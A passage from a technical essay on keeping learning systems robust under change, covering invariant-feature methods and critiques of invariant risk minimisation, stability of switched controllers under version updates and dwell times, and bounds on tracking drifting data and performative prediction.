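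A model trained at the start and then frozen predicts X₁ + X₂. It is wrong by (b − 1)X₂, so its excess error (its mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) is (b − 1)². A model that uses X₁ alone has an excess error of b².

| b | Frozen full model | X₁ alone | Always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The two models have equal error at b = 0.5, a quarter of the way through the drift. Once b is negative, the frozen full model does worse than always guessing the mean. Averaged over the drift, its excess error is 4/3, compared with 1/3 for the model that uses X₁ alone. The smaller model never does worse than it did at the start, so it passes an anchored rule with zero tolerance, although it starts with a much higher error than the full model.

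The smaller model is not always the better choice. If b had stopped at 0.6, ignoring X₂ would have made predictions worse on average for no benefit. If the developer knew that b would stay between 0 and 1, a fixed coefficient of 0.5 on X₂ would keep the excess error at or below 0.25, while the excess error of a model using only X₁ could reach 1. Dropping X₂ is the best fixed defence only if b can go as far below zero as above it.

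### Keeping the stable part and relearning the rest

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, generalise this example. They write the coefficients of a linear relation at time t as

γₜ = β + δₜ,

where β is constant and δₜ changes. In the drifting example, β is (1, 0) and δₜ is (0, b). They count a fixed coefficient vector as time-invariant if its prediction is uncorrelated with its own error at every moment. This requires less than invariant causal prediction does, because the size of the error may vary, and X₁ alone satisfies it.

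To find the split, the method first looks for directions in the input data that stay uncorrelated throughout the record, even as their variances change. It then checks whether the coefficients for each group of directions stay constant. Groups that pass form the invariant part, and the rest form the residual part. A direction can be a mixture of several inputs, so the method can find a stable combination even if no single input has a stable coefficient.

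Without recent labelled data, one predicts with β alone. With recent data, one estimates δₜ as well. An adaptive model of this kind follows b as it falls, and its advantage over a model that relearns everything is that it has fewer numbers to estimate. With n old observations, m recent ones and p inputs, of which the invariant part takes up k dimensions, its error is of the order of

k/n + (p − k)/m,

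whereas a method that uses only the recent data can't in general do better than about p/m. In the drifting example, suppose the noise has variance 1, there are 16 recent observations and the old record is very long. Estimating b alone then costs an excess error of roughly 1/16, and relearning both coefficients costs about twice that. Ignoring X₂ costs b², so adaptation pays once b is further than about 0.25 from zero. In simulations with ten inputs, Lazzaretto and colleagues found a large advantage for short windows of recent data, which mostly disappeared as the windows grew.

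Unlike the frozen models, the adaptive model requires correct answers for recent cases soon after they occur. The coefficient must also stay nearly constant while those cases accumulate, which limits the speed of drift the model can follow. A clinic that learns who was infected after a day can probably adapt, but a screening programme that waits three years for some of its answers will find it much harder.

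Their test on physical equipment shows how much predictive accuracy a model can lose by using only the invariant part. A sensor at the end of a tunnel measured light from a strong lamp behind two polarising filters and from two weak LEDs that the filters did not affect. The angle between the filters changed over time, which changed the lamp's effect on the sensor. The researchers fitted models to 7,000 observations and tested them on the next 1,000, when the angle was much smaller. They measured the share of variance explained, which is negative for a model worse than a constant guess. Ordinary regression fell from 0.558 on the old data to −10.703 on the new. A worst-case method, which maximises the lowest explained variance seen in the past, fell from 0.477 to −2.194. The invariant part alone rose from 0.019 to 0.062.

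The method was the only one of the three that helped on the new data, but it explained about 6% of the variance, because most of the light came from the lamp, whose effect was not stable. It also found only one invariant direction where the physics suggested two, probably because the lamp's brightness was slightly correlated with one of the LEDs. The method therefore missed part of what was stable, even though the equipment was built for such experiments.

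### Invariant risk minimisation

These methods start with a list of meaningful inputs, but an image is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which tries to learn the stable features themselves. A network Φ turns the input into features, and a simple classifier β makes the prediction from them. As Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) state it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the aim is to

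minimise the average of Rᵉ(Φ, β) over the training environments, subject to β being the best classifier on Φ in each of them,

where Rᵉ is the risk in environment e. In practice, training adds a penalty that grows when a change to β would reduce the risk in some environment.

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that must tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training images stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the model learns to look at the colour of the ground and memorises the exceptions. It then misclassifies every new cow on a beach. If 90% of the cows stand on grass in one set of images and 60% in another, the best weight on "green" differs between the two, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises the model for relying on it, but if the figure is 90% in both, "green" passes as invariant.

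Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how many environments it takes to exclude all such features. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while dₑ others have one that varies between environments. If everything is linear and each environment provides unlimited data, IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, its optimum relies on the unstable features and has a lower training risk than the right predictor.

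Suppose there are two unstable features and each month is one environment. In January only the first feature indicates the label, and in February only the second does, equally strongly. Neither is stable, but their sum is equally informative in both months, so IRM accepts it. In March both features indicate the wrong label, so a model that relies on their sum predicts wrongly. Training data from March would have shown that the sum is unstable too. At this rate, a system with 100 unstable features would need 101 suitably different months, or more than eight years of data.

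For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training environments and all features everywhere else. It incurs almost no penalty, because it relies on unstable features only where there is hardly any training data. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinary model, and it can be wrong nearly all the time if the unstable relations have reversed. The construction proves only that such a predictor exists, and training might not find it. But the objective does little to steer training away from it, and the linear result is stronger because it concerns the optimum itself.

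IRM has several variants, including V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe V-REx as more stable in practice, but add that researchers designed these methods mainly for classification and had not adapted them to the kind of text generation they study. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to the variants, so the critique still applies. Requiring equal risk also brings back the earlier conflict, in which constant error can favour an effect over a cause.

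Recent work tends to state the condition openly instead of removing it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, calls it crucial that the misleading correlations vary across the training environments while the useful ones do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a misleading feature can look invariant if the right things don't vary across the environments. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) proves that a related method approaches the best invariant model in its class, with an error term that comes from enforcing stability, but the theorem assumes that the problem has the required invariance. These are reasonable replies to the criticism that IRM lacks guarantees, but the developer still has to find out whether the condition is true.

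### Why past invariance may not last

Even with unlimited data from every past environment, we could not be certain what would happen in the next one. Before b began to fall in the drifting example, X₂ had as good a record as X₁, and any test on that record would have accepted both. The coefficient of X₁ could also start to change at any time, and if it fell from 1 to below 0.5, the model that uses X₁ alone would be worse than guessing the mean. Lazzaretto and colleagues explicitly assume that the split they find in the past still holds at every future time, and their theorems about prediction depend on this assumption.

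Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, argues that a model's fit to its training data is a poor guide to truth, because agreement within the observed domain is no evidence of agreement outside it. For example, a model that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly may fail on four digits. He prefers to judge a statement by whether it survives relevant changes of circumstance. But his argument also applies to this test, since a relation that has survived every observed change may still fail under a new kind. In physics, a theory can specify which changes are relevant, but a clinic has no comparable theory of the next strain.

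A long record gives only limited assurance that a relation will keep holding. Suppose a relation has held for 60 months and, generously, that it has the same chance of breaking in every month. A monthly chance of 5% is still barely compatible with the record, because the relation would then have a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, of lasting 60 months. At that rate, it would have a 46% chance of breaking within the next year. If the 60 months were all much alike, they are even weaker evidence about an unusual one.

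The variety of conditions a model has been tested in is better evidence that it will keep working than the length of its record. Weichwald and Peters tested this idea on brain recordings, treating each person as a separate environment. They trained 120 models on five people and compared ways of choosing among the models. Leaving out one person at a time was slightly better at identifying models that worked on four new people than leaving out blocks or single observations. The corresponding check for a drifting system is to leave out whole periods, preferably ones in which something important changed. The gain was small, though, and people doing the same task in a laboratory probably differ less than the world before and after a pandemic.

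Knowledge of the mechanism can supply information that past data lack. In the light tunnel, there is a physical reason why the angle of the filters can't alter the effect of the LEDs. Relations that depend on human behaviour are less secure. Weichwald and Peters mention the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people may adapt to a new policy and so undo the regularity it relied on. A fraud detector has the same problem once fraudsters learn which signs it uses.

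The objection is correct, but it doesn't favour the alternatives, because no method can predict anything without some assumption about how the future resembles the past. The model with X₁ alone makes a weaker assumption than the frozen full model, since it requires only one coefficient to stay the same rather than both. The adaptive model allows b to change, but assumes that the next case will resemble the last few.

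A developer can put the assumption into the domain of the robustness criterion. Let a be the coefficient of X₁, which has been 1 so far. The excess error of the model that uses X₁ alone is then (a − 1)² + b². If a stays within 0.1 of 1 and b stays between −1 and 1, the excess error is at most 1.01. This statement remains true however the coefficients change, because it applies only while they stay within those limits. Checking whether they are still within the limits requires new data with correct answers.

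## Is a system robust if each of its versions is?

A developer who updates a model every month can check each version separately and trust the whole sequence if the system has no memory and its outputs do not affect its later inputs. Each version then only has to meet the criterion on the inputs it receives while in service. If the system carries information from one step to the next, or acts on the world that supplies its inputs, every version can pass its own test while the sequence fails.

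### When separate checks suffice

Suppose a mammography model scores each image by itself, and its scores have no influence on which women come in later. If version v is in use in period t, its risk in that period is R(θᵥ, Pₜ), which includes no term for earlier versions. If each version keeps its risk within τ on its own set of distributions 𝒬ᵥ, the system meets the worst-case criterion in every period in which Pₜ belongs to the set of the version in use. The sets can differ, so a version used only from January to March does not have to keep its risk within τ on August's distribution.

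This argument has limits even for simple systems. It covers only criteria about each version's own performance. A rule that compares versions, such as the step rule, requires testing pairs of versions. The developer also has to test each version before it goes into service, which means assuming that 𝒬ᵥ will include the distributions that occur while that version is in use.

The argument no longer holds when there is feedback, because the inputs of one version then depend on what earlier versions did. This can happen even if the model has no memory. A lane-keeping controller can compute each steering command from the current camera image alone, but that image depends on where earlier commands have put the car. Because the car's position reflects those earlier commands, the controller and the car have to be analysed together.

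### Two stable versions that are unstable together

Suppose that the state of such a system consists of two errors, say the car's distance from the middle of the lane and its error in heading. Two versions of the controller change these errors at each step by the matrices

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Version A halves both errors but also adds twice the second error to the first. Version B, whose matrix is the transpose of A, halves both and adds twice the first to the second. (The numbers make the arithmetic easy and do not describe a real car.)

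Each version is stable by itself because its matrix has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks the directions it leaves unchanged. If they are all below 1 in size, repeated use of the matrix eventually shrinks every disturbance toward zero. For example, if a gust of wind leaves the errors at (0, 1) and version A stays in use, they become (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.06), then keep shrinking.

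Now let the versions alternate. The same gust leads to (2, 0.5) under A, then (1, 4.25) under B, (9, 2.1) under A and (4.5, 19.1) under B. Each version temporarily enlarges one error before reducing it, and the other version takes over at that point and amplifies the enlarged error. One step of A followed by one of B has the matrix

BA = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]],

whose eigenvalues solve λ² − 4.5λ + 0.0625 = 0. The larger is about 4.49, so the disturbance grows by that factor every two steps, or about 1,800-fold in ten. No single step of either version can lengthen a disturbance by more than √4.49, or about 2.12, which makes alternation the worst possible order.

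Restricting updates to a region of acceptable weights remedies small losses that add up, but it does not help here because both versions are acceptable and would be in the region. A system can also be stable when every version fails its individual test. Suppose one version doubles the first error and cuts the second to a tenth at each step, and another does the reverse. Each is unstable alone, but alternating them multiplies both errors by 0.2 every two steps.

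Control engineers call this arrangement a switched system. It consists of subsystems and a signal that determines which one is active, as when a driver changes gear. For an updated AI system, the subsystems are the versions and the signal is the update schedule. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reviews the conditions under which a system that switches between stable subsystems is itself stable.

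### One measure that every version reduces

The strictest condition allows the versions to change on any schedule, because it requires a single measure V of the disturbance's size to fall at every step, whichever version is active. This measure, called a common Lyapunov function, must also be positive except when there is no disturbance.

Versions A and B each have such a function, but not the same one. For A we can use V_A = x₁² + 16x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the two errors, and for B we can use V_B = 16x₁² + x₂². When A acts on the state (0, 1), V_A falls from 16 to 8 while V_B rises from 1 to 64.25. No single function works for both versions, because it would have to fall along the alternating sequence, in which the disturbance grows.

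If we replace the off-diagonal 2 in both matrices with a number below 0.75, the ordinary squared length x₁² + x₂² falls at every step under both versions, so every schedule is safe. If the number is above 0.75, alternating between the versions makes disturbances grow. The eigenvalue is 0.5 in all these cases, so checking each version's eigenvalues cannot distinguish the safe pairs from the dangerous ones.

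Some families of matrices always have a common Lyapunov function. If stable matrices commute, meaning that their product is the same in any order, then any schedule has the same effect as running all of one version's steps and then all of the other's, so disturbances die out. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse prove a more general result in *Stability of switched systems*: if the algebra generated by the matrices is "solvable", they have a common quadratic Lyapunov function. A and B do not commute, and they cannot meet this wider condition either, because disturbances do not die out when the system alternates between them.

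A computer can search efficiently for a common quadratic function, although Shorten and colleagues note that the usual method becomes ineffective with a very large number of subsystems. A failed search does not show that a system is unstable, because some switched systems are stable under every schedule without having a common quadratic function, and the common function they do have may be arbitrarily complicated. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether disturbances stay bounded under all possible sequences. Testing repeating schedules does not prove stability either, unless all of the infinitely many such schedules pass with a common margin.

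A developer can still prove stability in a particular case despite these results. But the results suggest designing for stability instead of checking for it afterwards, especially since a developer rarely knows the future versions. A developer can choose V at the start and accept an update only if V still decreases under the new version. Any sequence of accepted versions is then stable, but this rule also rejects some good versions that would have needed a different V.

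### Waiting between updates

Without a common function, a developer can still limit how often the versions change. Holding version A for k steps has the matrix

Aᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ [[1, 4k], [0, 1]].

The harmful entry grows in proportion to k, but the factor in front halves at each step, so their product eventually shrinks toward zero. The table shows what happens if A and B alternate, each used for the same number of steps at a time.

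| Steps per version | Growth factor per full cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

With four steps, a disturbance grows so slowly that it takes more than 700 steps to double, and a 100-step test would show an increase of only about 10%. With five steps, the disturbance shrinks quickly.

The dwell time is the minimum time between switches. Shorten and colleagues attribute a sufficient test to the control theorist A. Stephen Morse: no disturbance may be longer at the end of a version's period in use than at the start. In the example, four steps can lengthen a disturbance by 0.4%, while five or more always shorten it, by at least 37%. Irregular schedules are therefore safe too, provided each version stays in use for at least five steps. The test usually overestimates the necessary wait, but here five steps is the exact minimum.

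Lyapunov functions give another estimate. V_A falls by at least 34% at each step of A, and a switch to B replaces it with V_B, which can be up to 16 times as large. Seven steps are enough to offset that factor, so this method asks for two more steps than necessary. Hespanha and Morse extended the idea to an average dwell time. Their condition is

N(t₁, t₂) ≤ N₀ + (t₂ − t₁)/τ,

where N is the number of switches between two times, N₀ is an allowance for bursts and τ is the average dwell time. The average has to be long enough, but an occasional quick switch, such as an emergency return to the previous version, does no lasting harm. In the example, running A for six steps and B for one, over and over, is stable.

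Alternatively, updates can be timed by the system's state rather than elapsed time. Michael Branicky's rule lets the system switch to a version only if that version's Lyapunov function is no higher than when the system last left it. This allows an early update when the system is undisturbed and delays one during a disturbance, though poorly chosen functions can make the delays much too long.

In 2007 Shorten and colleagues complained that research had made very little progress on finding the shortest safe dwell time, but there has been more progress since. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems* (2021) seeks criteria that are no stricter than necessary for systems like the two-matrix example whose dwell time is restricted to a range. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) describes the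 theory for fixed dwell times as rather mature because it now includes theorems in both directions.

The same paper states that the subsystems must share an equilibrium, a condition that AI updates may well violate. A and B both have their equilibrium at zero error. If one version of a heating controller has a target of 20 degrees and the next has a target of 21, each update is itself a disturbance, and waiting longer before the next update only brings the room closer to the new target. For such a pair, one can prove at most that the temperature stays within some band.

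### Changing gradually

If sudden switches cause the trouble, phasing in the new version slowly seems a natural remedy. In 1969 the engineer Charles Desoer proved that disturbances decay exponentially in a continuously varying system if the system would be stable with its matrix frozen at any moment and the matrix changes slowly enough. As Shorten and colleagues explain, a Lyapunov function determines how slowly the matrix must change.

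The condition on frozen moments is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer phases in version B by mixing its commands with those of version A, starting with a share s of zero and ending at one. In a linear system the matrices mix in the same proportion, which gives

[[0.5, 2(1 − s)], [2s, 0.5]],

with eigenvalues 0.5 ± 2√(s(1 − s)). At an equal mixture the larger one is 1.5, so the compromise between two stable versions is unstable even if nobody ever changes it. The same is true of every share between about 7% and 93%. A slow transition would spend most of its time in this range and do more harm than an abrupt one.

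The developer can instead first reduce the off-diagonal 2 in A to zero and then raise the corresponding number in B from zero to 2. Every intermediate version has the eigenvalue 0.5. V_A falls throughout the first half and V_B throughout the second, so the transition is safe to repeat in either direction if each half lasts at least seven steps. The safety of a gradual update therefore depends on its intermediate versions as well as its speed, and tests of the first and last versions do not cover those in between.

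When we know in advance how a system will change, we can also analyse the change directly. Biertümpfel (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Linear Time-Varying Systems with Application to Aerospace Systems*, computes worst-case bounds for a space launcher during its ascent and an aircraft during automatic landing, and compares them with large sets of random simulations. These bounds cover a limited period, so failure depends on how large a disturbance becomes within that period. If A and B alternate for only four steps, for example, a disturbance grows at most about twentyfold, which may or may not be acceptable. The bounds also cover temporary peaks, which eigenvalues miss. Most AI developers can't use this method as it stands, because they don't know in advance how their model's weights will change.

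### Disturbances that keep coming

So far there has been one gust and then calm, but a system in service meets new disturbances all the time. Input-to-state stability, a notion from control theory that goes back to work by Eduardo Sontag in 1989, covers this case. With xₜ for the state and u for the disturbances, it requires

|xₜ| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(the largest |u| so far).

The function β shrinks to zero over time, so the effect of the starting state fades. The function γ is zero when there are no disturbances and increases with their size. For example, if an error that starts at x₀ halves at each step and then receives a new disturbance of at most 1, its size after t steps is at most 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 2. In the four-part definition, the target is the state and the modifier is the whole sequence of disturbances. The tolerance is no longer a constant, because small disturbances must have small effects.

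This formula needs a state with a measurable size, which software often lacks. Paulo Tabuada and co-authors adapted the idea to cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical equipment. Tabuada, Caliskan and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, develop a notion for the software part. Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, cover both parts by replacing sizes with costs. An input cost I measures how bad a disturbance is, whether it is sensor noise or a lost message, and an output cost O measures how far the behaviour is from the desired one. The system is robust if, in every possible run and at every time t,

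O(t) ≤ max over t′ ≤ t of μ(γ(I(t′)), t − t′) + ρ.

Here γ converts the cost of a disturbance into the cost of its immediate effect, μ reduces that cost as time passes after the disturbance, and ρ is a permanent allowance. Suppose that γ doubles the cost, μ halves the result at each further step and ρ is zero. After a single disturbance of cost 3, the output cost can be at most 6 immediately, 3 one step later and 1.5 the step after that. If disturbances of cost 3 never stop, the output cost may stay at 6 but can't go higher. So bounded disturbances have bounded effects, and the effects of a passing disturbance fade away. Because the costs are measured against desired behaviour rather than the system's starting level, a uniformly bad system fails unless ρ is large.

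Rungger and Tabuada contrast their notion of robustness with an older one, which treats a program as a fixed function from inputs to outputs and calls it robust if the function is continuous. The older notion assumes that the program finishes, whereas a control system runs indefinitely. It suits a classifier tested on separate images, while Rungger and Tabuada's notion suits a car in traffic.

The definition can also cover updates if the state includes the version in use. The possible runs then include those under every update schedule the developer permits. The pair A and B fails if the developer can switch versions at any time, because the effects of one gust grow without limit when the versions alternate daily. The pair passes if each version has to stay in use for five steps.

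For systems with finitely many states, an algorithm can check the inequality in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For larger systems, Rungger and Tabuada use a simplified finite model. For every run of the real system, the model must have a matching run whose input costs are no higher and whose output costs are no lower. Any bound proved for the model then holds for the real system. Finding such a model is the hard part, and engineers usually do this for systems very different from a neural network that processes camera images.

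*RobTL* (2022) proposes a formal language for such requirements and treats robustness more generally, as a property of the distance between a system's disturbed and undisturbed behaviour over time. It also argues that different applications need different notions of robustness. For instance, it is not enough for the effects of a disturbance to fade if the first effect is a collision.

### Which AI systems resemble the example

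Learned controllers are the closest match to this example. A neural network that steers a vehicle is not linear, but if the network is smooth, a matrix approximately describes how it and the vehicle behave together near a steady state. If two versions have the matrices A and B, alternating between them amplifies small disturbances until the approximation breaks down. What happens next depends on how the network behaves farther from the steady state, so the example proves that small errors grow, but not that the vehicle crashes. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their actions, are also harder to test. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* that these controllers have no fixed data set, because their data come from their own interaction with the environment.

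Recurrent models read a sequence step by step and keep a hidden state. In selective state-space models, a recent type, the current input determines how the model updates that state. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) observes that such a model behaves like a switched system whose switching signal is the input data. The danger therefore exists even within a single version whose weights never change. A common Lyapunov function is the natural remedy, because nobody can impose a dwell time on the input and an attacker who controls the input also controls the switching. The paper studies how one quadratic energy function can persist across the switches, what this requires of the mechanism that selects the updates, and when the model is input-to-state stable. A designer can also rule out the counterexample in the hidden state by using only diagonal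 matrices with entries between 0 and 1, because each component then shrinks separately for any input. But a stable hidden state guarantees only that old disturbances fade, and the model's answers may still be wrong.

When a model adapts to its own stream of inputs, its weights are the state and each batch of data determines the next update. This resembles a switched system, but the example of the two matrices may be misleading. Suppose every batch has a bowl-shaped loss with the same lowest point, and the model takes plain gradient steps, each a small move directly down the slope. The update matrices are then symmetric, and a stable symmetric matrix never lengthens a disturbance. Squared length is therefore a common Lyapunov function for all the updates, so no order of batches can cause the instability in that example.

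Real adaptation departs from these assumptions. The loss usually has a different lowest point for each batch, so there is no shared equilibrium. Many training methods use momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. The state then includes the last step as well as the weights, and the matrices are no longer symmetric, so the argument for stability fails. The losses used without labels also need not be bowl-shaped. Models do sometimes collapse during adaptation, but a collapse can have other causes, so it is not enough to confirm the switching mechanism. Retraining on data that earlier versions have influenced creates a slower feedback loop, in which the data is part of the state.

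The analogy is weakest for agents with persistent memory, such as language models that keep notes between tasks. After an update, the new version may inherit its predecessor's notes, including any mistakes in them. Two versions might each correct their own mistakes reliably but misread each other's notes, much as A and B each amplify what the other leaves behind. This is only a possibility, because the result for matrices doesn't apply to text, which has no obvious size or equilibrium. The approach with costs is more promising because it needs neither. One could count false notes as the input cost and failed tasks as the output cost, then insert errors and observe whether their effects fade, including across updates. This test could reveal a failure, but guaranteeing robustness would require a bound for every sequence of notes and versions.

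## How much change can a learning system keep up with?

A system whose updates never interfere with one another can still fall behind the world it learns from, because each new version needs data and the world keeps changing while the system collects them. How far behind it falls depends partly on whether it causes the change itself. The simplest case is change that would have happened anyway, such as the arrival of a new strain of a virus.

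### Choosing how much of the past to use

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier on the w most recent labelled examples. If w is small, chance has a large influence on which classifier looks best. If w is large, many of the examples come from conditions that no longer exist. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call the two resulting errors the statistical error and the drift error. Leaving out constants, their sum is at most

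√(d/w) + wΔ.

Here Δ is the most the data distribution can change from one example to the next, measured by the largest change in the probability of any event. The complexity d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class of models can label in every possible way. It is 10 for a linear classifier with nine inputs and an intercept. The sum is an upper limit on how much worse the retrained model performs on today's data than the best model in its class.

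With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, three windows compare as follows.

| Examples used | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the best window, w = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3), which is about 630 here. The error at that window is proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). If the drift is ten times slower, the best window grows to about 2,900 examples and the error falls to about 0.09. Because of the cube root, halving the error requires drift eight times slower. Philip Long proved in 1998 that a learner can achieve this rate, and Mazzetto and Upfal note that no method has a better rate in the worst case.

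Since Δ is the drift per labelled example, a developer can reduce it by labelling faster. If the world changes by 1% a day and the developer labels 100 examples a day, Δ is 0.0001, as in the table. If the developer labels only ten a day, Δ is 0.001 and the best achievable sum rises to about 0.41.

The formula gives a guarantee for the tracking rule, which compares a system with the best attainable performance at each moment. It also shows that a developer can't choose the rule's domain and tolerance independently. If the domain allows drift of Δ per example, a tolerance far below (dΔ)^(1/3) can't be achieved in the worst case. For large neural networks, however, the formula is nearly useless. With d at one million, keeping the sum at 0.19 would require a Δ of one in a billion. Such networks often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, so they may well track faster drift than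 it guarantees.

A learner can keep up with faster drift when its labels contain less noise. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, study a case with no label noise. The distribution of inputs stays fixed while the correct labelling changes, and at each moment some model in the learner's class is exactly right. The learner picks the model that disagrees with the fewest recent examples.

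Under these conditions the statistical error falls roughly as d/w instead of √(d/w). With the numbers from the table, and again leaving out constants and a logarithm, the best window is about 316 examples and the error about 0.06. The drift the learner can tolerate is then proportional to ε², where ε is the permitted error rate. Helmbold and Long also prove that, for linear and box-shaped classifiers, no algorithm can tolerate drift above a constant times ε²/d, however much computing power it has.

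### Drift of unknown speed

A developer has to know Δ to choose the best window, which is rarely possible. Mazzetto and Upfal's method instead chooses the window from the data. It starts with a window containing only the latest example and tests whether to double it. For a window of r examples, the test compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r by finding the model in the class whose average loss differs most between the two. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, the window doubles and the test repeats. Otherwise, the method stops and uses the latest r examples.

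Doubling the window always lowers the statistical error, and it raises the drift error by no more than the distance between the two windows. The method can estimate that distance because both windows contain many examples. It cannot directly estimate the distance between today's distribution and an older one, because it has only one example from today's.

The resulting error is, up to a constant factor, as small as if the developer had known the drift and chosen the window accordingly. If there is no drift, the method uses at least half of the record. It also copes well with a distribution that moves back and forth between two similar states, because the bound depends on how far the past is from the present, not on the total movement in between.

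The guarantee is weak because the proof multiplies the statistical error by a constant factor of 21. For the table's example, this would push the bound above 1, where it is uninformative. The method may still choose good windows in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it for samples of this size. The method also requires searching the whole class for the model that differs most between the windows, which is a hard training problem for a large neural network. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) tightens the bound for the simpler task of estimating the frequencies of separate categories, by using the data to estimate the statistical error as well.

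### A budget for change

Limiting the drift at every step rules out a world that is calm for a year and then changes overnight. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the total instead. Let fₜ(x) be the expected cost of choice x in period t. Their variation budget V requires that

the sum over t of the largest |fₜ(x) − fₜ₋₁(x)| for any x is at most V.

The budget for change allows many small changes or a few large ones. The learner's dynamic regret is its total loss minus the total loss from making the best choice in each period. This benchmark is harder to match than the best single choice in hindsight. For example, if the loss from choosing x is x² in the first half of the periods and x² − 2x in the second, the best single choice is ½, but switching from 0 to 1 halfway lowers the loss by ¼ in every period.

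If the costs are convex and the learner sees only a noisy version of their slope, the lowest achievable dynamic regret over T periods is of the order of

V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The regret per period is (V/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average change, as in the window formula. With T = 1,000 and V = 1, total regret is of order 100, compared with about 32 when nothing changes. If the costs also have a minimum curvature, the regret per period improves to the square root of the average change. Chen, Wang and Wang (2017), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures*, refine the budget so that a change counts for less if it is brief or affects only a small part of the range of choices.

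The method that achieves the cube-root rate is simple. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for B periods, then restarts it. Let S(B) be the algorithm's regret over B periods against the best single choice. The total dynamic regret is then at most

(T/B)·S(B) + 2BV,

with T/B rounded up. The first term is the cost of starting afresh so often, and the second is the cost of using one fixed standard within each block while the world moves. Researchers in continual learning usually treat forgetting as a fault, but here the guarantee depends on it.

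Besbes and colleagues prove that if V grows in proportion to T, so that the world keeps changing at a steady average rate, the dynamic regret also grows in proportion to T. The learner never catches up completely, however long it runs, but its average gap per period is small if the average change is small. A bound on total regret has the same weakness as the average rule, because a regret of 100 over 1,000 periods could mean a gap of 0.1 in each period, or a gap of 1 for 100 periods in a row and none in the rest.

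All of these results restrict how much the world can change, and Helmbold and Long explain why they must. Suppose that before each case, a coin toss decides whether the correct answer for every input is "yes" or "no". Past cases then contain no information about the next one, so every learner will be wrong half the time on average. Even if the coin is tossed again before only 2% of cases, any learner will be wrong on at least 1% of cases on average. The domain of a tracking criterion therefore has to limit the change.

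### When the system causes the change

Mazzetto and Upfal assume that the examples are independent, which fails when people act on a model's output. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. To describe them, they replace the fixed distribution P with a distribution map D(θ), the data that result when the model with weights θ is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

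PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], for z from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss and z is one case.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model, so the developer has no reason to change it.

As an invented example, suppose that a company forecasts how much house prices will rise each month, in per cent. Without a forecast, prices would rise by μ. Each forecast point adds ε points, because buyers hurry to get in first. The company retrains every month by setting the next forecast to the latest actual rise, so

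θ_next = μ + εθ.

Let μ = 1 and let the first forecast be zero. If ε = 0.5, the next forecasts are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they settle at 2. That forecast is correct, though the forecast itself causes half of the rise. If ε = 1.2, the next forecasts are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. There is still a stable forecast at −5, since a forecast of a 5% fall would come true, but retraining moves away from it unless the company starts there.

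*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses the same kind of response and shows that if it is too strong, each gradient step, however small, takes the model farther from the stable point.

The general condition for convergence involves three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the weights move by one unit. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one must shift probability to turn one into the other.
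- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is the least upward curvature of the loss, as a function of the weights.

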